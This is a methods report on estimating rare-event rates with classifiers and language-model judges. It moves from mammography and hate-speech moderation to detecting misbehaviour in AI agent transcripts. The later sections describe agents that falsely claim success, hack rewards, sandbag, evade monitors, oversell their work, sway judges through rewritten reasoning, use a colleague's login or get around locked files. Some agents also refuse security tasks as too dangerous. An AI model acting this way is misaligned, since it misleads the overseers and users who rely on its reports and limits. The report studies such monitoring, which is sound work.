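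Lin and colleagues avoided that loss by showing their eight annotators all 100 verbs, with the most relevant first. The language model reordered the list but removed nothing from it, so the actual saving was from 504 verbs to 100. The saving in time may be different, because people probably don't spend equal time on every verb in a ranked list. The test photographs came from only ten of the 504 categories, so the loss could be larger or smaller for the others.

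### Timing people with and without suggestions

Many estimates of the effort saved by semi-automatic annotation come from simulations that reuse existing human labels. *Applying Cooperative Machine Learning to Speed Up the Annotation of Social Signals*, which also relied on a simulation, noted in 2018 that few studies had used such methods to label new data.

Studies that timed annotators found savings ranging from none to large. *AnnoABSA* (2026) tested a tool for marking opinions about particular features of a product or service. In a small paired test, suggestions from a language model reduced the average time per example by 30.5%. The paper also cites time savings of 36% for X-ray images and 73% for propaganda in tweets. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025), experts recording details of events, such as the country, took 25% less time with suggestions,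 even though some were wrong. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) found only a small reduction in time when annotators marked the roles that words play in a sentence, and Schroeder and colleagues found no reduction for quotes about health and vaccines.

These figures compare the time people spent on each item, excluding software set-up and auditing of the results. None of the tasks was a search for a rare event, where most of the saving comes from items that nobody reads. If suggestions made each check 30% faster, the 1,000 flagged items in the archive would take 12 hours instead of 17, and the total with set-up would fall from 57 hours to 52. Five hours is a small saving given the risk that reviewers simply agree with the suggestions. Even if blind review doubled the time per check, the total would be only 73 hours.

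Breast screening provides better evidence about rare events. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which software selected 1,345 mammograms, 12.4% of the total, for an additional human reading. Readers called back 55 of the women selected, 11 of whom had cancer. About 90% of the extra readings took no longer than a routine one, which averages 59 seconds. Readers dismissed more than half of the flagged cases after looking at earlier mammograms, and dismissals took less time than callbacks.

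At 59 seconds each, a reading time taken from an earlier study, the extra readings would have taken about 22 hours, or two hours per additional cancer. A stricter threshold would have flagged 896 mammograms and found 10 of the 11 cancers, so finding the last one took another 449 readings. These figures show that false alarms can be quick to dismiss, but not how long it would have taken to find the same cancers without software.

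A much larger comparison, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covered 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI software and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women. Two radiologists still read each mammogram, so the software did not reduce the number of readings. Radiologists chose whether to use the software, so some of the difference in detection could come from which examinations they used it for.

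A large saving in one task may have little effect on someone's overall workload. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* calculated the effect of replacing with AI one of the two radiologists who read each screening mammogram in Norway. This would halve the number of human readings, but the saving in total workload would be only low to moderate, because each reading takes 30–60 seconds and radiologists have many other duties.

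### Staffing a moderation queue

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimated how many reviewers a platform would need to check posts from the top of a classifier's ranking. They used tweets in eight languages from one day in September 2022. Three people labelled each tweet in a sample, and on average 0.29% were hateful, close to the archive's prevalence.

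The classifiers were poor at labelling tweets as hateful or not, but much better at ranking them. About half of the hateful tweets scored in the top 3.2%. Average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect ranking, ranged from 0.02 in Turkish to 0.31 in French.

The simulation assumed that moderators work eight hours a day. The main version assumed 100 tweets an hour and three moderators for each tweet, which the team considers more work than platforms do. The table also shows the least demanding version. Costs are given as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

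| Goal | Moderators per tweet | Tweets per hour | Moderators needed | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure to hate | 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure to hate | 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 1.3% |
| Find 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 100 | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| Find 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 200 | 4,442 | 2.8% |

To find 80% of hateful tweets in the main version, the moderators would review about 7.1 million of roughly 98 million tweets a day. About 180,000 of the tweets they review would be hateful, a precision of 2.5%. Finding as many by reading tweets at random would take about 293,000 moderators, so the ranking reduces the work by a factor of 11.

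Preventing exposure takes less labour because most hateful tweets reach few people. Two thirds received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the 11% with the most engagement accounted for 80% of the total. For this goal, the simulation therefore ranked tweets by early engagement as well as by the classifier's score. It also used early engagement to measure the exposure prevented, which probably overstates the practical benefit, since moderators can't prevent engagement that has already happened.

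With the staffing that Twitter reported in 2023, moderators would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hateful tweets in the six languages with staffing figures. The share of hateful tweets they found would have ranged from about 1% in Spanish to 25% in German.

The costs include moderators' wages but not training, management, computing or the labelled sample needed to measure recall. At 100 labels an hour, the 1.6 million labels the study collected would take 16,000 hours, which is less than six moderators' work for a year. That hardly matters for a platform that needs thousands of moderators, but in the archive, set-up alone takes more than twice as long as checking the flagged items.

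The larger uncertainty is how reliably moderators would recognise hateful tweets. The simulation assumes that they catch every one they review, although the study's own annotators agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful. If moderators missed a fifth of the hateful tweets they reviewed, they would have to review every hateful tweet on the platform, down to the lowest-ranked, to remove 80% of them. The ranking might then save very little labour.

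## What changes when the events are in AI agent transcripts

Suppose the archive's 100,000 items are transcripts of AI agents, and 200 of them contain a false claim of success. The sampling mathematics doesn't change. Precision still depends on recall, the false positive rate and prevalence, and if an audit of 1,000 unflagged transcripts finds no events, the classifier could still have missed as many as 297.

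Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used an extended rule of three to plan a search for faults in tests of AI agents. If a reader recognises a share *s* of the events and finds none in *n* random transcripts, the upper limit on prevalence is

3 ÷ (*n* × *s*)

To show that fewer than 5% of transcripts contain a violation, people who catch 80% of violations need to read about 75 transcripts and find none. A language model that catches half needs to read about 120. To show that fewer than 0.2% do, the same people would have to read 1,875 and find none.

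The warning about clusters also applies to agent transcripts. Agents often attempt each task several times, so 400 transcripts may come from only 40 tasks. The event, the classifier and the human check all differ from those in recordings.

### Choosing what counts as one item

Some agent misbehaviour, such as a single command that deletes the wrong file, is as easy to locate as a bird call, which has a start and an end. A false claim of success involves at least two places, the final message and the failed test that contradicts it, which may be hundreds of steps earlier. An omission, such as paying a refund without checking that the customer is eligible, has no location, so a reader has to read every step before the payment to know that the check is missing.

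Labels can apply to single messages, chunks of a transcript or whole transcripts. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* that one tool call is enough to identify a timeout, but detecting an inconsistency may require the whole conversation. In their search for refusals, they labelled whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and then do the task anyway.

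The prevalence of an event depends on the unit being labelled. If every transcript has 50 messages and each false claim occupies one, the event occurs in 0.2% of transcripts but only 0.004% of messages. False alarms also accumulate across messages, as they do across video frames. If a judge wrongly flags one event-free message in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it raises false alarms in about 4,900 transcripts, compared with 850 in the original archive. Labelling whole transcripts avoids this, but language models tend to overlook details in the middle of long texts, so Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting the transcripts when the event allows it.

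Counting becomes harder when several agents work together. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, analysed one attempt at a machine-learning research project in which the main agent launched 79 sub-agents and the run generated 13 million tokens. The attempt counts as one item if the unit is a run and 80 if the unit is an agent. If a sub-agent invents a result and the main agent reports it, the main agent's transcript contains only a claim based on the sub-agent's report.

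Prevalence also depends on which runs are counted. An agent can falsely claim success only if it failed, and many logs already record whether it did. If 10,000 of the 100,000 runs failed, all 200 false claims are among them, and prevalence there is 2%. Reading random failed runs therefore turns up false claims ten times as often as reading random runs from the full set. However, restricting the search to recorded failures excludes runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program into recording a pass.

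### The rubric as part of the measuring instrument

A bird-call classifier learns from labelled examples, and the written definition is mainly for the people who label them. A language-model judge works directly from the definition, so editing its wording changes the detector and may also change what counts as an event.

Mohl and colleagues graded violations from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a clear violation that affects the result). In 298 transcripts, people found 32 clear violations in which the agent had access to the answer, a rate of 11%. Also counting grade 1 (potential violations) raises the count to 63 and the rate to 21%, with the same transcripts and grades.

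Pilditch and colleagues warn that analysts make many such choices, including the unit, the rubric and the judge model, and that even reasonable ones can together produce a finding nobody can reproduce. Their software records these choices alongside the results. In the research project, the judge gave each of the main agent's 580 outputs a single label for its principal activity, and labelled only two as forming hypotheses. The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or it may have formed them while mainly doing something else, which the single label would hide. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. The judge gave 82% of outputs the same label in all five repetitions, which shows that the labels are stable but not that they are correct, since a judge can repeat the same mistake.

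### Building a judge

Dubois and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, divide the work into seven steps: define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, turn the purpose into a precise question, build the detector, validate it and use the results. In their example, agents scored unexpectedly badly on a set of computer security challenges. The team read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found agents that had declined important steps as too dangerous or had given up halfway.

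They first searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals, but the wording varied, especially between generations of models, and some clear refusals contained none of the obvious words. An agent can also avoid a task by working on something else, and no list of keywords would reliably catch that.

The team then wrote a rubric for a language-model judge, with four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent still makes meaningful progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task). On the first few transcripts, the judge sometimes continued the security challenge instead of grading the transcript. To prevent this, the instructions have to mark where the transcript begins and ends and state that the judge's job is to grade it.

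The guide recommends defining every category in the rubric and giving examples of what does and doesn't belong in it. The judge may also need information that isn't in the transcript, such as the intended solution when checking for cheating. Any change to what counts as an event should go into the rubric, so that people and the judge use the same definition.

The judge should explain its decision and cite the relevant passages before giving a label. Judges sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, and a citation lets a person check the claim quickly. Citations help catch false alarms but not missed events, because an unflagged transcript has no cited passage to check. It is also hard to cite evidence when the event is something the agent failed to do.

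To validate the judge, people label a sample that covers every rubric category, different task outcomes, and both confident and uncertain verdicts. They should not see the judge's answers, and subjective categories need several raters. If the judge outputs only detections, people must also check some of the transcripts it did not flag. The sample deliberately has a larger share of rare and difficult cases than the archive, so the results must be weighted before they are used to estimate error rates for the whole archive.

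Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.998 for telling refusals from non-refusals in 400 samples, and 99.0% accuracy across the four categories. The guide names GPT-5 as the judge but attributes the result to Sonnet 4. A researcher labelled the samples, which the team considered acceptable because refusals are fairly objective. During the review, the team also found agents that abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, so they added this to the definition of indirect refusal and checked the new version against the validation set again. They can use that check to see whether the change worked as intended, but they would need transcripts that had not influenced the rubric to get an unbiased error estimate. Mohl and colleagues avoided this problem by finalizing their judges before running them on the test transcripts.

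A change of judge model requires a new validation of the whole setup, because another model may interpret the same rubric differently.

Two tools automate much of the routine work. Inspect Scout, an open-source library from Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, filters transcripts and runs keyword searches or language-model judges on them. It links each verdict to the messages cited and compares the results with human labels. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, is designed more for exploration and uses a language model to help users look for patterns across many transcripts. With either tool, people still have to supply the labels used to check whether a judge is right.

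### High agreement on rare misbehaviour

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents for 11 kinds of misbehaviour. Ordinary programs detected seven of them, such as unrequested file deletions, mostly by comparing the agent's files with the originals. Language-model judges looked for the other four in the logs. To check the judges, three annotators labelled 200 randomly chosen runs, and the majority label counted as correct. The table shows the two judges that agreed most with the annotators overall.

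| Misbehaviour | Gemini 3 Flash, agreement | Gemini 3 Flash, kappa | Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreement | Claude Sonnet 4.5, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading too few or too many files | 96.5% | 0.85 | 85.0% | 0.08 |
| Not carrying out the task as instructed | 72.0% | 0.37 | 68.5% | −0.12 |
| Changing the computing environment unnecessarily | 92.5% | −0.01 | 98.0% | −0.01 |
| Using excessive computing resources | 93.5% | −0.02 | 98.0% | −0.01 |

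Do and colleagues conclude that judges agree strongly with people on everything except instruction following. The kappa values support this only for Gemini's labels on file reading. The paper attributes the values near zero to the rarity of violations, which makes chance agreement very high.

Rarity explains part of the result, but the judges also failed to find the rare cases. If both measures describe the same 200 runs, the figures for environment changes can only mean that the annotators found one violation and both judges missed it. Gemini flagged 14 other runs and Claude flagged three, all false alarms. A judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with the annotators on 99.5% of runs. Do and colleagues used Gemini for their main results, which put environment violations at up to 53% of runs for one agent on one group of tasks. Violations may well be more common in that group, but the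 check provides no evidence that Gemini can recognise them.

Judging whether an agent read particular files is easier than judging whether it followed its instructions, because the judge receives a list of the files and has to find the commands that read them. To judge instruction following, the judge has to track everything the agent did across a long log and work out the combined effect, since a late step can undo an earlier one. Disagreements about the rarer misbehaviours were also concentrated in runs with exceptionally long logs.

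Planting faults is one way to get more positives for validation. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, copied correct customer-service transcripts and introduced one fault into each copy, such as a refund without an eligibility check. One judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply, so it could not detect four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It still flagged 34–76% of these faults. It flagged the correct versions of the same transcripts just as often, so its recall on these faults was only its false alarm rate.

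When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all the faults of these four types and none of 100 correct transcripts. But it flagged only 9 of 50 transcripts whose reply contained an invented promise, so a judge that receives the whole transcript may still fail to compare the agent's final statement with the evidence.

Finding no false positives in 100 correct transcripts also leaves precision very uncertain. The false positive rate could still be as high as 3.6%, and Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of transcripts contained a fault, precision could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. At the archive's prevalence of 0.2%, it could be below 5%. These judges were small models and the agent was a fixed script, so the recall figures may not apply elsewhere. The uncertainty about precision applies to any judge tested on 100 event-free transcripts.

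### What people can and cannot verify

A reviewer can confirm a clear bird call in seconds, but checking a transcript may require following code and long tool outputs. Mohl and colleagues note that some evaluation runs use between 100 million and 1 billion tokens per task. A cited passage shortens the search, but the reviewer may still need to read much of the rest of the transcript to understand it.

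Some of the evidence isn't in the transcript. In one test, agents reproduce published research, and missing software packages look like a fault unless the reviewer knows that the designers left them out on purpose. In a security test, an agent used a secret key that it had apparently memorised during training, and neither the reviewer nor the judges were sure whether this was a violation. When Mohl and colleagues gave agents the correct solution, the transcripts rarely showed clearly that the agents had it. In such cases, reviewers who rely on the transcript alone will miss the same events as the judge, so the judge's measured recall will be too high. The reviewers in this study could therefore consult the test's code, search the web and use a language model for help.

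The study used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges to look for four flaws in tests of AI agents. For each test, people reviewed about 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts when that many were available, and the team weighted the results to represent the full set.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4, precision | GPT-5.4, recall | Sonnet 4.6, precision | Sonnet 4.6, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer available to the agent | 39% | 70% | 62% | 42% |
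| Unclear answer format | 37% | 25% | 31% | 45% |
| Success possible by guessing | 62% | 93% | 69% | 44% |
| Broken tools | 16% | 74% | 12% | 17% |

The weighting made a large difference to estimated recall. For unclear answer formats, GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of the 20 cases that people confirmed, an unweighted recall of 70%. But the six unflagged cases came from a small sample and represented many more, so the weighted estimate is only 25%, with an interval from 13% to 51%. All the recall estimates are rough because people confirmed only 10 to 62 cases of each flaw.

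Precision would be much lower for a rarer event. If GPT-5.4 kept the error rates it had for available answers, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct at a prevalence of 0.2%.

The human labels are also uncertain. Reviewers of the test transcripts could see the judges' output, which could have anchored their labels, as found in other annotation work, and made the judges look more accurate than they are. Reviewers also reasonably disagreed about what counted as a violation, and settled ambiguous cases as a group. Mohl and colleagues warn that people may have missed some violations.

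Even so, the judges found flaws that would have been hard to find by reading random transcripts. In one case, an agent searched a project's version history, found the official fix for the bug it was supposed to resolve and copied it, including the comments. A person could easily confirm this once the judge had pointed to the relevant messages. The judges were therefore more useful for collecting examples than for measuring how common the flaws were.

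### When the judge and the agent make the same mistake

An agent's own account of its work can sway a judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that rewriting only the agent's stated reasoning made judges more likely to accept failed tasks as successes. If the agent and the judge are based on the same model, both may also misread an instruction in the same way and conclude that the agent finished the task. Dubois and colleagues note that judges sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models.

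These shared errors matter for capture–recapture because it can't use the overlap between two detectors to estimate how many events both miss for the same reason. Suppose 60 of the 200 false claims come with an explanation that every judge accepts. Even if two judges' errors on the other 140 claims are independent, the estimated total will be about 140. A judge that finds 112 of the claims will then appear to have a recall of 80%, but its actual recall is 56%.

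A second run of the same judge is an especially poor second detector. When Mohl and colleagues looked for available answers, repeated runs of GPT-5.4 agreed with one another much more closely than with Sonnet 4.6. A different model may make more independent errors, but the same explanation could still mislead both.

A random audit sample avoids the need for a second judge, but reviewers must be able to recognise the event. Reviewers who begin with the agent's summary or the judge's explanation may accept the same false claim, so they should look at the test results and files first.

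### A judge validated on last year's agents

Companies replace their models often, and a new agent may misbehave in ways that did not appear in the validation set. The varied wording of refusals is a mild example. Mohl and colleagues also found that judges flagged transcripts more often when the agent tried to get around the test than when it attempted the task in good faith. The flag rate for a flaw in the test therefore depended partly on which agent took the test.

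Unfamiliar kinds of transcript can also cause errors. The development set for these judges contained no conversations between an agent and a customer. In the test set, GPT-5.4 treated ordinary customer messages, such as an order number, as leaked answers. Sonnet 4.6, given the same instructions, interpreted the example correctly.

A new model can also change what the transcript records. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, followed the seven-step guide to build a judge that looks for answers inconsistent with the reasoning before them. DeepSeek V4 Pro provided extended reasoning and Gemini 3.1 Pro only a summary. GPT-5.4 provided neither under the settings used, so Santano had to leave it out. Gemini had the highest inconsistency rate on any single test, at 26%, while DeepSeek's rate on that test was 15%. Some of this difference could come from summaries that omit the steps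 leading to the answer.

The choice of judge mattered in this study too, as Claude Haiku 4.5 missed many of the subtler inconsistencies and Santano switched to Claude Opus 4.6. Even Opus missed all five examples of self-contradictory reasoning in the 60 validation transcripts, so the results would barely show it if a new agent made this error more often.

Checking only flagged transcripts can hide a large change in how often an event occurs. Suppose a new agent makes false claims in 375 of 100,000 runs, up from 200, but the claims are more subtle and the judge's recall falls from 75% to 40%. People would still confirm 150 events. Re-scoring old transcripts would not reveal the change either.

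A project therefore needs a new audit sample for each new agent model, including transcripts the judge did not flag. It can still use the old judge's scores to decide how many transcripts to draw from each stratum, even if those scores have become less accurate. It can also add old and planted events as a separate test of whether the judge still detects familiar misbehaviour in the new agent's transcripts, but only the randomly drawn transcripts can include kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen before.

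## Published studies of agent transcripts and what their checking supports

Mohl and colleagues had people check about as many unflagged transcripts as flagged ones, which let them estimate both precision and recall. Other published studies of agent misbehaviour checked different parts of their data, so their checks support different claims.

### MALT and its presumed benign runs

In October 2025, the research organisation METR released MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts in which 21 models work on 403 software and research tasks. METR built it to test judges that look for reward hacking, where an agent gets around a task's constraints instead of solving it as intended, and sandbagging, where an agent deliberately performs worse than it can.

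| Part of MALT | Runs | Where they came from | Reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural misbehaviour | 171 | Odd scores, keyword searches, earlier human labelling and some model-assisted search | All |
| Prompted misbehaviour | 1,505 | Instructions telling a model to underperform in various ways | All |
| Benign | 1,014 | Ordinary runs | All |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | Ordinary runs in which METR had detected nothing | None |

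The natural runs include 103 examples of reward hacking. These are labels on 98 runs, because five runs have two labels each.

METR expects about 6% of the presumed benign labels, or about 494 runs, to be wrong. That is nearly five times the number of natural reward-hacking examples. METR bases the 6% on the reviewed runs but doesn't define an error. Since these labels are all "benign", an error is presumably a run that a reviewer would have labelled as some kind of misbehaviour.

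The 6% figure may come from the counts in METR's summary table. People reviewed 1,053 runs by Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and gave 65 of them (6.2%) at least one such label. Only 27 of the 65 were reward hacking. The others included runs where the agent gave up early or showed that it knew it was being tested. If this is the basis for the 6%, about 210 of the 494 runs would contain reward hacking, still twice as many as METR found.

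However, the same rate may not apply to the unreviewed runs. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 produced 988 of the 1,014 reviewed benign runs but only four of the 8,229 unreviewed ones, which come mostly from older models. METR had also removed the misbehaviour it found, so less should remain.

Treating all the presumed benign runs as event-free would make a good judge look worse than it is. If 494 of them contain misbehaviour, a perfect judge would flag all 494 and appear to have a false positive rate of 6%. METR avoids this by testing its judges only on reviewed runs.

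### What the detection rates mean when events are rare

METR's judges score each transcript from 0 to 10. METR measures their performance by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive run scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best judges reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

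METR also reports recall at a false positive rate of 5%, because its staff have time to review roughly that share of runs during an evaluation. At that rate, the best judges detected 87% of the reward-hacking runs and 78% of the sandbagging runs. METR summarises these results as 80–90%.

Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on how common misbehaviour is, but precision does. The next table shows the precision of a judge with 85% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

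| Setting | Share of runs that are positive | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewed runs in MALT | 62% | 97% |
| MALT's reward-hacking test (98 positive and 1,014 benign runs) | 8.8% | 62% |
| An archive with 1% prevalence | 1% | 15% |
| The archive of 100,000 items | 0.2% | 3% |

At 1% prevalence, people would read about 58 of every 1,000 runs and find eight or nine of the ten events. METR concludes that its judges are useful when people can review some false positives but need significant improvement when very few are acceptable.

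The 87% is also uncertain because it comes from only 98 runs. If those runs are independent, the 95% interval is about 79% to 92%. The interval would be wider if several runs came from the same task.

The positive and benign runs in MALT come from different models. OpenAI's o3 produced 44 of the 98 reward-hacking runs but only one of the reviewed benign runs, so the dataset can't show how often the judges raise false alarms on o3. All 1,505 prompted runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced none of the reviewed benign runs. Some of the separation between positive and benign scores could therefore reflect differences between the models' transcripts. This would be a bigger problem for a classifier trained on MALT, which could learn to recognise the model instead of the misbehaviour, than for METR's judges, which only received written instructions.

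### Recall on events that a search has found

A natural case of reward hacking could enter MALT only if METR noticed it. METR was less likely to notice a run with an ordinary score and none of the listed keywords. The 87% therefore measures how well the judges detect the kinds of events that METR's search finds.

Suppose an archive contains 300 events. The search finds 100 of them, and a judge flags 87 of those. The search misses the other 200, which are subtler. If the judge would flag 40% of the missed events, its recall across all 300 is 56%, but a test on only the found events gives 87%.

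The error in a judge's measured recall depends partly on how the examples were found. When a language model helps with the search, it is likely to find examples that a similar model can recognise, which favours the judge. Searching for odd scores is less prone to this bias because the scores don't depend on how anyone reads the transcript. Comparing a judge's recall on the runs found by each method would give some idea of how large the bias is.

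Using other methods, METR found a few obvious cases of reward hacking that its judges had not flagged. In one run, an agent interfered with the timing of its own test. The judge, based on o4-mini, scored the run 0, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

The sandbagging result depends mainly on prompted examples. METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning to remove mentions of the instruction. A check of 100 runs found no incorrect edits, which by the rule of three still allows an error rate of up to 3%. The larger concern is whether the prompted examples are realistic. METR warns that they are often obvious, and that real sandbagging may be more subtle and in some cases may be impossible to detect from a transcript. It found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, including the most severe.

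Hiding the agent's reasoning lowered the judges' performance on sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the agent's code. Rewriting the reasoning to make it vague, multilingual or full of irrelevant detail also had little effect.

METR considers a strong result on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. It also warns against using the share of positive labels as a base rate, because that share depends on how it selected runs for review. MALT is most useful for comparing judges on the same runs, or for finding the kinds of events a judge misses.

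### Severe cases in real coding sessions

Estimating how often agents misbehave in ordinary use requires transcripts that nobody selected for misbehaviour. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) uses about 8,600 coding sessions. Some came from Transluce's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of about 6,000 sessions by open-source developers.

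The team looked for overselling, where an agent describes its work as more complete or better tested than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion, where it weakens a check on its work without permission. They counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

Claude Fable drafted a rubric for each behaviour, and the team edited it. They ran the rubrics on 100 randomly chosen sessions and revised them after spot-checking the cases marked severe. They also compared the verdicts with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts. For each case marked severe, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then made the strongest argument it could that the behaviour was absent and decided whether to overturn the verdict. The team reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again. Claude Opus 5 was the final judge.

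| Behaviour | Public sessions, any severity | Public sessions, severe | Transluce's sessions, any severity | Transluce's sessions, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The sceptical verifier can remove false alarms but can't find missed events, because it receives only cases already marked severe. Transluce describes no random audit of the sessions its judge did not flag, and reports no precision or recall. The percentages are flag rates from a carefully refined judge.

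Even a small false positive rate would greatly inflate the measured rate. Of the 4,990 public sessions judged for monitor evasion, 1.9%, or about 95, were marked severe. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of sessions without a severe case as severe, about 50 of those 95 would be false alarms. Missed cases would lower the measured rate. The next table uses the Rogan–Gladen correction to show the true rate under different assumptions.

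| Assumed false positive rate | True rate if recall is 100% | True rate if recall is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

The results on Transluce's own sessions are some evidence that the false positive rate is below 1%. The judge labeled at most one of the 3,671 sessions as severe monitor evasion, since the reported rate rounds to 0.0%. Even if that label was wrong, the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate for such sessions would be about 0.13%.

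The public sessions may produce more false alarms, though, because they contain many more mild cases that a judge could mistake for severe ones. The judge found mild monitor evasion in 12.8% of the public sessions, or about 640. If it had marked about 7% of the truly mild cases as severe, it would have produced 50 false severe cases.

An audit could reduce this uncertainty by having people check all 95 severe cases and a random 300 of the other sessions. If the 300 contained no severe cases, the upper limit on missed cases would be about 49, and recall would be at least 66%. This audit would be much easier than one of the archive of 100,000 items, because the collection is smaller and severe cases are about ten times as common.

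### One user with almost half the cases

One user's sessions contained 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion. Transluce calls this almost half, which fits a total of 95, but its chart of cases by user adds up to only 76. The team suggests that this user's projects may have had unusually explicit rules for reviewing code. Many coding sessions require no review, so they give an agent no check to evade.

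Excluding this user's severe cases but keeping their other sessions would lower the rate from 1.9% to about 1.1%. Having so many of the severe cases come from one user also makes the rate a much less certain prediction for other users. If all sessions were independent, the standard error would be about 0.2 percentage points. Grouping the cases in the chart by user and treating users as independent gives a standard error of about 0.8 points, though this is rough because it ignores how many sessions each user contributed.

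The public sessions are also concentrated in a few projects. For *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, researchers filtered the collection to 716 sessions and found that about 31 in a random 100 would have come from one code repository. They limited each repository to four sessions and got 100 sessions from 41 repositories. This sample covers more kinds of project, but its mix of sessions differs from that of the full collection.

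Transluce also warns against comparing models, because developers use them for different tasks. Its judge found overselling in 62% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17% of sessions with Claude Opus 4.7, but these rates come from only 37 and 46 sessions.

### Counting what users objected to

The largest of these studies, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), analysed 20,574 coding sessions, 5,785 of them from the same public collection. It counted an episode only if the user corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. This gives the judge visible evidence to look for, but leaves out anything that users didn't notice or fixed themselves without comment.

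GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes in all. In a second pass, the same model checked whether the evidence supported each one, and kept 16,118. The team added this pass after reading 100 proposals and finding two common errors. In some proposals, the model had marked an agent's behaviour as a problem although the user had not objected to it. In others, it had attributed a failure to the agent when the cause might have been outside the transcript.

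Two experts then checked a random sample of 200 episodes that the second pass had kept, and 93% were genuine (95% interval: 89% to 96%). This is good evidence of precision because the sample was drawn at random from the final output. Before discussion, the experts disagreed on six of the 200 episodes. That is 97% agreement, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.77 if each expert had accepted about 93% of the episodes.

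The evidence on missed episodes is weaker. Two annotators rated 30 sessions from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that the software had captured every valid episode and 1 meant that its list was partly complete. The average was 1.77, which is what 23 complete and seven partly complete sessions would give. This suggests that the software finds most of the episodes that users visibly objected to. But the average can't be converted into recall, because a session with one missed episode out of two could get the same rating as a session with one missed out of ten.

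The definition of the event strongly affects how common it appears. Inaccurate reports by agents about their own work make up 22.6% of the episodes, or about 3,640, so at most 18% of the sessions contain one. Transluce's judge found overselling in 34.7% of the public sessions it was applied to. Its rubric doesn't require an objection from the user, and it counts unsupported claims about minor parts of a task even if the agent corrects them later. The two studies also cover different mixtures of sessions, so the gap between their rates is weak evidence of which judge is more accurate.

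Tang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 label the severity of each episode. It labelled 90.5% as wasting users' effort or reducing their trust without damaging their software or systems. When experts labelled 100 episodes themselves, the model's labels matched theirs in only 64%. If the model put about 90 of these episodes in the effort-or-trust category, the experts must have disagreed with it on at least 26 of them. They could have seen actual damage or no harm at all, so the true share could be quite different from 90.5%. The experts initially agreed with each other on severity in 71% of cases. Checking whether an episode happened therefore doesn't establish how serious it was.

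The same caution applies to the reported trends. The reported rate of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of all episodes. The 200 checked episodes support the overall precision estimate, but there are too few per month to show that precision stayed constant. The rate would also change if users became more or less likely to object, even if agents behaved the same.

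### Thirty blind checks

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* measures how often agents misbehave in situations designed to tempt them. The researchers cut real coding sessions short and continued them with a language model that played the user and supplied the results of the agent's commands. This model steered each session towards one of three temptations: using a colleague's login, getting around a locked file, or changing files when the user had only asked a question. A judge for each temptation then read what the agent did after the cut.

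A person checked ten transcripts for each judge, four with positive verdicts, three with negative verdicts, and three that were borderline. The person saw the rubric but not the judge's verdict or the agent's name.

| Judge | Cases the person could decide | Agreed with the judge | Weighted precision | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a colleague's login | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Getting around a locked file | 8 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
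| Acting on a question | 10 | 7 | 55% | 100% |

In all three disagreements, the agent had edited only comments or documents while answering a question, and the person didn't count this as a real change. The rubric counts any edit, so the researchers kept the judge's verdicts.

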